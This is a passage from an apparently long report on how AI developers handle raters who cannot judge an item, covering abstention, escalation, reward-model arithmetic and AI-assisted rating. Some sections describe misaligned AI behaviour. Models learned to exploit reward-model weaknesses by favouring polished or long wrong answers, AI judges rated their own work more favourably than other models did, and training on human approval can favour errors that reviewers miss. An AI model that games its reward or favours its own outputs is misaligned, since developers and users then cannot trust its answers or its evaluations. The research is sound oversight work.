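of a mark for a wrong answer. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a mark, and a blind guess is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 on average. A student who can rule out one option gains about 0.06 marks on average by guessing among the other four, and one who can rule out two gains about 0.17. Students with any useful knowledge should therefore answer, but cautious students often don't.

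The economist Katherine Baldiga tested whether people skip questions they are unsure of in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), using practice questions for the SAT subject tests that US colleges have used in admissions. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When there was a penalty and the questions were presented as an SAT, women skipped more questions than men, although the two groups did not differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions scored lower than others with the same knowledge. The main SAT dropped its penalty for wrong answers in 2016.

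A rater's abstention rate likewise depends on both how much the rater knows and how willing they are to judge when unsure. Suppose two raters each see 100 pairs. Both have a 95% chance of being right on 60 of the pairs and a 65% chance on the other 40, and the developer wants them to pass on any pair where their chance is below 70%. The cautious rater passes on all 40, as asked, while the bold rater passes on none and so appears to know more. If the cautious rater also gave a best guess on those 40, both raters would be right about 83% of the time. The wide range among the workers who labelled complaints might come from differences in willingness like this or from real differences in knowledge, and we can't tell which from their abstention rates alone.

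Unlike an exam board, a developer can accept "cannot judge" and still ask for a best guess on a small sample of those items, without letting the guess affect the rater's pay. If the guesses are no better than chance, the rater is abstaining on the right items. If they are 90% right, the rater is too cautious, and the developer is paying specialists to judge items the rater could have handled.

### What it costs to pass an item on

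Even when a skip pays as much as an answer, declining can take longer. A rater may read 500 words about chemotherapy before finding that the judgment depends on a drug they have never heard of. If the form then requires them to explain what they don't know, a rater with 15 minutes for the task has a good reason to pick a response and move on. Choosing from a short menu of subjects, such as "medicine" or "code", would take seconds, and the developer would know where to send the item.

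Admitting ignorance can also be embarrassing or look bad on a performance record. In the surveys that Krosnick and colleagues analysed, people chose "no opinion" more often when they answered in secret than when they answered aloud. The researchers link the option's appeal to low effort, but reluctance to look ignorant in front of an interviewer would produce the same difference. Raters whose supervisors can see every skip may well behave like the people who answered aloud. A developer could reduce this pressure by judging raters on whether they skip the right items, and by saying so in the guidelines.

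The developer's costs are easier to calculate. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out that paying workers for "unsure" answers reduces the number of labels a fixed budget can buy. Escalating the items adds the specialists' fees. Suppose a developer pays raters $1 a pair for 10,000 pairs, and specialists charge $10 a pair. If raters pass on 3.4% of the pairs, as the workers did with the news stories, the specialists cost $3,400. At 15%, the rate in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, they cost $15,000, which is more than the $10,000 spent on the original ratings.

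Sending an item to another ordinary rater is cheaper and sometimes works well. Totakura and colleagues trained text classifiers on their workers' labels, giving each method of choosing what to label the same budget per round. On the film plots, one method paid several people to label each text and got about four texts per round, three of them labeled correctly. Another used a single worker per text and got about 28, only 13 of them labeled correctly. The classifier trained on the smaller, more accurate set did better. However, adding raters doesn't help with a story that all ten people mislabel.

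In a study by Philipp and colleagues, two physicians rated each of 18,000 answers. If any of the five answers to a question lacked a majority, a tenth physician rated all five. This produced a majority for 2,537 (92%) of the 2,770 answers that had lacked one. In the end, 2% of all answers had no majority.

This arrangement has a flaw that is easy to copy by accident. Philipp and colleagues took the majority among physicians who had not abstained, so if one physician abstained and the other said "correct", the answer had a majority of one, and the abstention did not by itself bring in anyone else. The tenth physician's ratings also turned 120 settled answers into ties. Each of these must have rested on a single usable vote, because a third vote cannot tie an answer on which two physicians agree. A developer who wants "cannot judge" to mean "ask someone else" needs to write that into the rule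 and count how many qualified people have judged each item.

The extra physician cast another vote, but the procedure did not match the question to that physician's specialty. A cardiologist who breaks a tie about a skin disease may know no more about it than the first two raters. Referral works best when the item goes to a person or source with the knowledge the first rater lacked. For a question about a published dose limit, that source might be a reference book, which the original rater could check if given another five minutes.

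### When no person is qualified

For some items, a rater who declines can pass the work to almost nobody. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

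At first the model seemed to have done worse, because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the experts who had supplied the problems. The experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. An ordinary escalation procedure, in which the specialist's judgment is final, would have recorded those correct answers as mistakes and trained a model to avoid them.

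The errors came to light because each problem had a numerical answer that was hard to guess, so when the model's answer differed from the expert's, at least one of them was wrong. At this level, it is sensible to recheck both answers after a mismatch, ideally without telling the expert which one came from the AI. This comparison would miss any problem where the model and the expert made the same mistake, because their answers would match and nobody would look again. Developers also cannot simply defer to the model, since GPT-6 Astra, without web search, wrongly dismissed two of the problems as impossible to solve.

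Many mathematical claims that raters pass on are better sent to a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests every step of a proof written in its formal language. Chandra and colleagues mention AI solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and to a conjecture about percolation. Both come with formal proofs, so raters don't have to follow the arguments to know that they hold. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the question people were asking, but a mathematician may be able to do that without being able to judge the proof.

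The method can check only what is stated formally. Lean can confirm the arithmetic that converts a patient's weight into a dose in milligrams, but not that the drug is safe for the patient, because that depends on trials and on facts about the body. Likewise, a formal derivation in physics is only as reliable as its assumptions about the world.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI focus on work that such checks cannot cover. They contrast "crisp" tasks, such as proofs, where success can be verified, with "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On others, people's judgement is systematically flawed, such as when they decide what a large body of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system. They expect that AI models may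 eventually support such conclusions with arguments that humans cannot follow.

An option to abstain may fail on these tasks. A reviewer who gets lost in an argument can say so, but training on human approval favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss and therefore don't flag. Bowkis and colleagues discuss splitting a task into parts that people can judge, or training models on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over. They regard both approaches as unsolved, partly because someone still has to put the parts together, and parts that share a hidden assumption can all be wrong at once.

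Other AI models are an obvious choice to take the items that raters pass on, but they need to be able to decline too. Philipp and colleagues gave nine models the same answers and the same "abstain" label as the physicians. Seven of the nine used it on no more than about 0.5% of answers. The two whose judgements came closest to the physicians', Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never used it. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about one answer in eight, almost the same rate as a typical physician, but because it never abstained, a developer had no indication of which answers to check. The two smallest models abstained most, on 4% and 6% of answers, but showed no clear tendency to do so more often on harder questions.

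These were older or smaller models running with little or no extended reasoning, so the strongest current ones may do better. Another reason to choose an AI judge carefully is that, in the same study, four of the five models that had also written answers rated their own work 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families rated it.

Allowing an automatic judge to abstain can work well. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) tested sets of simple labelling programs with and without the option to abstain. Abstaining raised the share of correct labels by 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points on three collections of text, and every item still got a label because when some programs abstained, others in the set labelled the item.

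People also seem to accept an AI system that sometimes declines. In their main experiment, Papenmeier and colleagues had 108 people label the laptop and jacket phrases with help from a simulated assistant. People labelled 42% of the ambiguous phrases correctly when the assistant made wrong suggestions on them, and 69% when it made none. They rated the assistant as no less competent or trustworthy when it made no suggestions on these phrases.

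If the rater, the specialist and the AI judge all decline, the developer can leave the item out of training or insist on a guess.

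## What forced guesses and abstentions do to a reward model

Whether a developer should insist on a guess depends on how the guessers go wrong. Take the painkiller pair again, in which A gives the right dose in clumsy prose and B gives a wrong dose in polished prose. Suppose that a large group of raters judges it and a share *p* of them choose A. A reward model that fits these ratings exactly will learn the gap

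$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula solved for the gap. Competent raters choose A 90% of the time, so on their own they produce a gap of 2.20.

Now suppose that 40% of the raters don't know the dose and pick at random. The share choosing A falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, and the gap falls to 1.05. The signal is less than half as strong, but A still scores higher, and would however many raters guessed, as long as some competent ones remained. The developer could make up for the weaker signal by collecting more ratings.

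Shared mistakes do more damage. Suppose instead that 60% of the raters judge by polish and choose A only 20% of the time. The share choosing A is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%, and the gap is −0.08. The reward model scores the wrong dose higher, and more ratings from the same people will only make the developer more confident in that result.

A gap of −0.08 looks negligible, but training magnifies it. Developers usually train the language model to earn high rewards while penalising it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best result under this rule multiplies the model's odds of giving A rather than B by

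$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the value that Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) use in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, a gap of −0.08 more than doubles the odds of the wrong answer. A gap of 1.05 multiplies the odds of the right one by about 35,000. For a single pair, it therefore matters much more which response scores higher than by how much.

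The size of the gap matters when a reward model has to trade one quality against another. Suppose it learns the value of a right dose from pairs that are equally well written, and the value of better prose from pairs that give the same dose. If competent raters judge the doses, a right dose adds 2.20 to the reward. If 80% of people prefer the better-written answer, better prose adds 1.39. A clumsy answer with the right dose then scores 0.81 higher than a polished answer with the wrong one. But if 40% of raters guess about doses, a right dose adds only 1.05, and the polished wrong answer scores 0.34 higher. Guesses that favor neither dose can still reverse the ranking, because they weaken the learned preference for the right dose without weakening the preference for better prose.

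Raters' choices sometimes contradict the true reward more often than they match it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, a 2026 paper on learning from preferences, compares people's choices with the true reward in two datasets from a simulated robot-hand task. The choices contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. The raters may have been judging something the reward leaves out, such as how smooth the movement looked, but a reward model that fitted their choices would still be wrong about the task.

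### Who abstains

Letting raters abstain can help or harm, depending on who abstains. On the painkiller pair, A wins again if half of the misled raters abstain, but falls further behind if half of the competent raters do.

| Who rates the pair | Share choosing A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% competent, 60% misled | 48% | −0.08 |
| The same, after half of the misled abstain | 60% | 0.41 |
| The same, after half of the competent abstain | 37.5% | −0.51 |

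Abstention raises the share choosing A only if the raters who abstain would have chosen A less often than those who still rate. If raters who would choose A and raters who would choose B abstain at the same rate, the share stays at 48% and the developer has fewer ratings. The developer can't tell from the abstention rate which has happened.

An option to abstain will probably help when raters are only guessing, because people tend to notice when they have no answer. If half of the guessers in the earlier example abstained, the share choosing A would rise from 74% to 80%. Polished wrong answers are more dangerous because the raters they mislead feel sure and keep rating, while a pharmacist who knows that the safe dose depends on the patient's age and liver may abstain. For such answers, a developer needs gold items to find out which raters are abstaining.

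### Four ways to treat an abstention

A developer can drop an abstention, record it as a tie, give it a soft label or have someone else rate the item. Suppose the 40% of raters who don't know the dose all abstain, and the competent 60% still choose A nine times out of ten.

| What the developer does | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| Forces the 40% to guess | 1.05 |
| Records each abstention as half a vote for each response | 1.05 |
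| Records each abstention as a tie, using a model with ties | 1.46 |
| Drops the abstentions | 2.20 |
| Gets replacement ratings from other competent raters | 2.20, with no loss of ratings |

The second row uses a soft label, which is a number *z* between 0 (B is better) and 1 (A is better) in place of a plain choice. The training penalty becomes

$$-z\,\ln\sigma(r_A - r_B) \;-\; (1-z)\,\ln\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

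and it is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing A equals the average *z*. Recording each abstention as 0.5 makes that average 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, exactly as if the raters had tossed coins. The developer has added an "I can't judge" button and then undone its effect.

Soft labels are more useful when the developer has tested the rater. If a rater's hesitant choices are right 60% of the time on gold items, *z* = 0.6 for the chosen response is a fair label for a pair that nobody else has rated.

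### Ties and graded preferences

Real ties deserve a place in the data, because two answers can be equally good. Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry formula to cover ties in 1967, and Liu, Ge and Zhu proposed using their version for language models. It adds a number θ, which is at least 1 and sets how readily people call a tie:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\text{A preferred}) - P(\text{B preferred})$$

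With θ = 2, two equally good responses produce a tie a third of the time. At a gap of 2.20 in A's favor, people choose A 82% of the time, B 5% and a tie 13%. With θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula is ordinary Bradley-Terry.

Forcing people to choose when they see a tie makes the reward model underestimate strong preferences. If the true reward gap between two responses is 2.20 and the forced choices split evenly, an ordinary reward model would learn a gap of 2.02 when θ = 2 and 1.45 when θ = 5, where a higher θ means more ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu derived this bias and corrected for it when training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. With a very small language model, the correction raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 53.3% to 60.4%. With a larger one, AI judges preferred the corrected model's answers about 54% to 56% of the time, excluding ties.

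The researchers had no human data with ties, so they had two AI models label ties in the same dataset. One found 847 and the other 3,553, which suggests that even what counts as "equally good" depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers trained on these labels, the tie model's advantage generally grew with the share of tied pairs.

The tie model still gives wrong results if some of the recorded ties come from raters who could not judge. In the painkiller example, 54% of ratings favour A, 6% favour B and 40% are abstentions. If the developer enters the abstentions as ties and fits θ to this pair, the estimated gap is 1.46 instead of 2.20. On a pair where everyone abstains, the estimated gap is zero, so the reward model learns that the two answers are equally good, even though no rater judged them to be.

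Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, take a simpler approach to ties, using the soft-label penalty with 0.5 for a tie and, on a five-level form, intermediate values for "slightly better" and "slightly worse". They argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people call a tie, so estimating θ is unnecessary. They also suggest telling raters what each label means in numbers, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

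To test the idea, they used a strong reward model to generate feedback at different levels of detail, then trained smaller reward models on that feedback. The table shows the smaller models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

| Feedback used in training | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
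| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of ties while keeping the number of pairs fixed. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties left the Llama model's RewardBench score about the same and improved the Gemma model's by nearly two points. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell to 44% and 49%, because a reward model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score. If a developer recorded abstentions as ties, a subject in which raters abstain on nearly everything would produce data that is nearly all ties.

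The theory behind the method assumes that individual errors cancel out. Liu, Pan and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. But they want to recover the average preference of the whole population. If only 48% of the population prefers the right dose, the assumption can hold perfectly and the reward model will still prefer the wrong dose.

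More recent work learns from the data how much better "slightly better" is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward gaps between two responses into seven intervals, one for each label from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and learns the boundaries during training. The paper's best method had the highest average on RewardBench in three of six comparisons with older ways of using graded labels. In one test it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Its errors were also 87% smaller on average, although part of that difference may reflect a smaller reward scale, since the method penalises large boundaries and the ordinary model doesn't.

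Their middle label covers both raters who find the responses about equal and raters who are "unsure which one is better". The method therefore places both kinds of rating in an interval around zero. A separate code for "I can't judge" would keep them apart.

### What is missing after the hard items go

Dropping abstentions gives the best result in the painkiller example because competent raters remain. Across a whole dataset, it leaves hard subjects underrepresented. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pairs are everyday requests and 200 are medical, with one rater for each pair. If raters abstain on 3% of the everyday pairs and 60% of the medical ones, 776 everyday pairs and 80 medical pairs remain. The medical share falls from 20% to 9%, but users will ask as many medical questions as before.

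The complaint data described earlier show a milder version of this. Developers also remove hard items themselves. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original release of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset had about 10,000 pairs, out of about 12,000 in the full set, because its makers had excluded those with high disagreement.

When abstentions remove the medical pairs from the training data, the reward model still has to score medical answers, and it will rely on whatever features predicted raters' preferences in the remaining pairs. On everyday requests, longer and more confident answers may often be better. Training then favors answers that score highly. If the reward model has learned little about doses and picks the most polished of 64 candidate answers, the dose in that answer is no more likely to be right than the doses in the others. The language model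 can therefore score well with wrong answers most easily in subjects where the reward model has seen the fewest informed ratings.

Easy pairs can encourage such shortcuts. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for AI-generated video with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows ties. Their data included 12,000 easy pairs of real and generated footage. They report that the model tended to separate these by superficial artefacts, which made it less sensitive to fine differences between two generated videos, so they capped how much the easy pairs could contribute to training. A dataset of ratings that has lost its hard items contains a larger share of easy pairs, the kind that caused this problem.

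Since 40% of the medical pairs remain, the developer can restore the balance by counting each one two and a half times. This works if the people who answered are as reliable as the people who abstained would have been. If mostly misled raters answered, the extra weight multiplies their mistakes.

### What an abstention can reveal

Dropping an abstention also discards the fact that someone abstained. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan showed in November 2026 that this fact can improve a classifier even when the rater gives no label. For example, if people tend to abstain on complaints that fall near the boundary between two categories, their abstentions can help a classifier locate that boundary.

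For a classifier with one adjustable number, their formula for the information gained by asking about an item reduces to

$$K = r\,J + r(1-r)\,q^2$$

where *r* is the chance that the rater answers, *J* is the information in a label, and *q* measures how strongly the chance of an answer depends on the classifier's number. The first term is the value of the label, reduced because it may never arrive. The second is the value of seeing whether the rater answers. It vanishes when *r* is 0 or 1, because an abstention that was certain to happen tells the developer nothing.

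That second term is smaller in practice because the developer also has to estimate how readily each rater abstains. Only the part of the abstention pattern that the rater's habits don't explain provides information about the classifier. In one of the paper's examples, abstentions are also least informative on the boundary, because uncertainty peaks there and barely changes when the boundary moves slightly.

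The gains from using abstentions were small. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan compared ways of choosing which complaints to ask about, using the real abstentions of the ten workers who had labelled them. After an initial 300 complaints and 600 more chosen by each method, the classifier's error rate was 23.1% with their method, 23.2% with a similar method that allowed for missing labels but drew nothing from the abstentions, and 24.7% with random selection. The 0.1-point advantage was statistically clear, but with only 150 additional complaints, choosing those the classifier was least sure about worked better.

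Simulations isolated the value of the abstention clue itself. The clue made a clear difference in only one of the six settings where abstentions carried information, and it lowered the error rate there by about 0.01 percentage points. The formula may explain why the effect is small with real workers. The term *r*(1 − *r*), which can be at most 0.25, was 0.14 on the hardest tenth of complaints, where *r* was about 0.83, and 0.03 on the easiest tenth.

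The method also assumes that every label a rater returns is correct, which was true in the complaint experiment only because the researchers had substituted correct labels. This assumption fails in the painkiller example, where most of the misled raters' answers are wrong. The method further assumes that, for a given item, the chance of an answer doesn't depend on what the right answer is. This fails for a nurse who spots an overdose at once but would need to look up a normal dose. Abstentions may still be worth recording for a reward model as a sign of which pairs need a better rater, but not as evidence about which response is better.

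### How much wrong labels matter

Experiments with swapped labels suggest how much guessing it takes to degrade a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. A rater who guesses at random gets half of the pairs wrong, so if 40% of raters guess, the damage is the same as swapping 20% of the labels in a set from competent raters.

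In Wu's experiments, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. Those rates are equivalent to between a third and two thirds of raters guessing. This roughly matches the painkiller example, in which the gap fell from 2.20 to 1.05 when 40% of raters guessed.

Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual quality check, by only 0.9 percentage points, although it reversed the model's preference on 11% of those pairs. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can barely change while the score gaps shrink and some reversals offset others. The held-out labels were also far from perfect. Fifty people whom Wu recruited agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time.

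As the labels got worse, the smaller model relied more on length. The correlation between its scores and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Random guesses don't favour long answers, so the model did not learn this preference from raters. A plausible explanation is that the noise weakened the effect of other features on its scores, so length had more influence.

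Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half of the labels swapped, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

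Errors on hard pairs seem to matter most. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the models lost nearly all of their signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This is worrying because raters who lack knowledge will make most of their mistakes on hard pairs. It is also puzzling, because under the Bradley-Terry penalty a wrong label on a clear pair should push the scores harder than one on a close pair. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what the model learns, but another team should repeat the experiment before developers rely on the result.

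Guessing may do less harm when labels are graded. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments, replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones did not visibly hurt the model, and it still learned something useful when half were replaced. Shifting labels by one level, as a habitually cautious rater might, made almost no difference even when it affected every pair. Neither test included raters who share a preference for the wrong response.

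Wrong answer keys are closer to that case, because a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested the effect of wrong keys in training where software rewards a language model for matching a known answer. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, with measurable losses when 20% to 30% of the keys were wrong. When half were wrong, models trained with several algorithms designed to improve the training still scored 3.1% to 7.3% below models given ordinary training on clean data.

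The number of wrong labels in existing datasets is hard to estimate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels at 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another dataset of human preferences, but below 4% in HelpSteer. It also reports that noise concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts. These estimates can't easily separate a missed error, such as a wrong dose, from a difference in taste, so they don't show how many raters were unable to judge the outputs.

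### Sending hard pairs to better raters

Specialмists' ratings help most when they replace the original ratings instead of being added to them. Suppose that 100 people have rated the painkiller pair and 48 chose A, the right answer. If specialists choose A 95% of the time, the developer would need to add about 34 specialist ratings to raise A's share of the total to 60%. If one specialist's rating replaced all 100, the label would be right 95% of the time.

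The largest example of this kind of relabelling is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Skywork. The project began with a pool of public preference pairs and had people verify a small part of it. The verifiers were not necessarily specialists, but they had better tools than most raters. They had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could also consult AI models, but could not simply adopt the models' answers.

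The researchers then trained a reward model and looked for verified pairs that it got wrong or was unsure about. For each one, software retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool. If *p* was the reward model's probability for the verified choice, the number retrieved was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

with fractions rounded up. A pair that the model got wrong brought in eight others, one at *p* = 0.6 brought in four, and one at *p* = 0.9 brought in one. Several AI models then relabelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs, and software used the resulting reward models to filter and relabel tens of millions more.

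Their 8-billion-parameter reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, averaged 79.3% across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%. Better starting models may explain some of the gain, but adding 12 million pairs without this checking produced almost no improvement, while adding checked pairs helped.

Skywork found its hard pairs by testing the reward model, so it did not need raters to abstain. This catches mistakes that raters make confidently and so would never flag, provided the verified set contains similar cases. But in the later, automatic stage, software kept pairs without relabelling them when the reward model was confident enough in the existing choice. If that model had learned to favour polished answers, it would be confident in the same wrong choices that misled raters make, and the software would keep them.

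A developer can also use a few verified labels to correct for errors in the rest. *CleanRM* (2026) does this for reward models and allows the chance of a wrong label to differ between pairs, as it does between pairs about poems and pairs about drug doses. Its premise is that training directly on noisy labels biases the reward model, so collecting more of them would not remove the bias. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) works out how to divide a fixed budget between expensive true labels and cheaper comparisons of AI-generated labels, which may be systematically biased. The gold items that a developer already has for testing raters could supply true labels for both methods.

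### Contested pairs

When competent and misled raters split almost evenly on a pair, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste. Zhang and colleagues studied such disagreements using individual raters' judgements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors and made-up facts contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

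Reward models scored these contested pairs almost as decisively as the ones people agreed on. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 even when most raters called a tie. Training on each person's rating separately made the models less decisive overall, but they still didn't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

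Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range would signal disagreement among raters. Given one randomly chosen pair of responses that raters disagreed on and one that they agreed on, such a model was 16 percentage points more likely than a standard reward model to rank the first pair as more contested.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops a similar idea, in which the reward model assigns a probability to each possible rating. Two peaks in these probabilities could represent two groups of raters with opposite views. The method beat earlier reward models by 2.9% to 7.4% on standard benchmarks. However, the paper's analysis shows that training pushes the preferred response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom. This may erase some of the uncertainty that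 the probabilities are meant to preserve.

Predicting that raters will disagree doesn't explain why they do. If some like long answers and others like short ones, it is reasonable to score the two responses about equally. Raters also split almost evenly on the painkiller pair, with 48% choosing A, but scoring those responses equally would mean treating a wrong dose as a matter of taste. The developer therefore has to find out what the raters disagreed about and send disputes over facts to someone who can check them.

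## What AI assistance does to raters' accuracy and confidence

An AI assistant might let the original rater do that checking. If the assistant finds the published dose limit and quotes it beside the two answers about the painkiller, a rater with no medical training can see which answer is right and no longer needs to abstain. But an assistant can also remove the sense of difficulty that would have made the rater abstain. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent AI answers weaken the signals that normally prompt people to check, especially in novices. A rater who knows nothing about doses may read a smooth explanation of why the wrong dose is safe and confidently choose that answer.

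### Sending people the items the AI is unsure about

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed test of these effects on a real rating task. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was the answer key.

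The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained how they related to each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and threw out badly formatted runs. They used the most common verdict as the AI's rating and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence, which could range from 50% to 100%.

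The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who rated them without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives the majority figure as 84.7%, still below the AI's.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone.

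The gain from this kind of routing is easy to work out. If the developer sends people a share *s* of the items, and on those items people are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, then

$$\text{gain over the AI alone} = s\,(h - a)$$

Here the gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. People who are less accurate than the AI overall can still raise accuracy if they do better than it on the items they receive. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences. Current models are also much stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so ordinary raters probably beat them on a smaller share of sentences.

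Routing by the AI's confidence misses confident errors, just as routing by the rater's confidence does. The published figures imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong and was more than 62% confident on about 125 of them, so no rater would have seen those 125. Catching such errors can mean sending raters many right answers too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong a quarter of the time and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as published studies find on average. To get the error rate among accepted answers down to 5%, a developer would have to reject 52% of the right answers. If the rejected answers went to raters, they would review about 62 of every 100 answers, including 39 that were already right.

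### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people rate the sentences it was unsure about. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated them. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
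|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.) Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but it led to over-reliance, where raters followed the AI into errors they would not have made alone. On-screen warnings that the verdict could be wrong did not prevent this. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. Search results alone made almost no difference, so the AI's choice of quotations seems to have been what helped.

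A majority vote makes the errors caused by over-reliance worse. If five raters each have a 64% chance of judging a sentence correctly and err independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, their majority is right only about 41% of the time. If all five have read the same wrong verdict from the AI, their shared error will look like a consensus.

If the table's figures held at other levels of AI accuracy, showing raters the verdict would be the best choice only when the AI was right on about 74% to 76% of the items. Below that range, showing quotations would work better. Above it, the AI's verdict would be more accurate than the raters who had read it, and the developer could simply use the verdict. Raters might respond differently to easier sentences, but in a later round that covered all 1,918, Jain and colleagues found no cut-off at which showing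 the verdict was the best choice.

Some forms of quotation can mislead raters. In an experiment described earlier, physicians resisted most wrong AI recommendations, but far fewer when the recommendation came with a citation. That citation supported a conclusion the physicians could see, whereas DeepMind's raters saw quotations without a conclusion and had to draw their own.

Paying raters for accuracy did not stop them from over-relying on the AI either. In another set of groups, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this bonus, unaided raters correctly rated 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it. Raters who were offered the same bonus but saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did far worse on these sentences than the unaided raters. They apparently thought that following the AI was the way to earn the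 bonus.

### What practice changed

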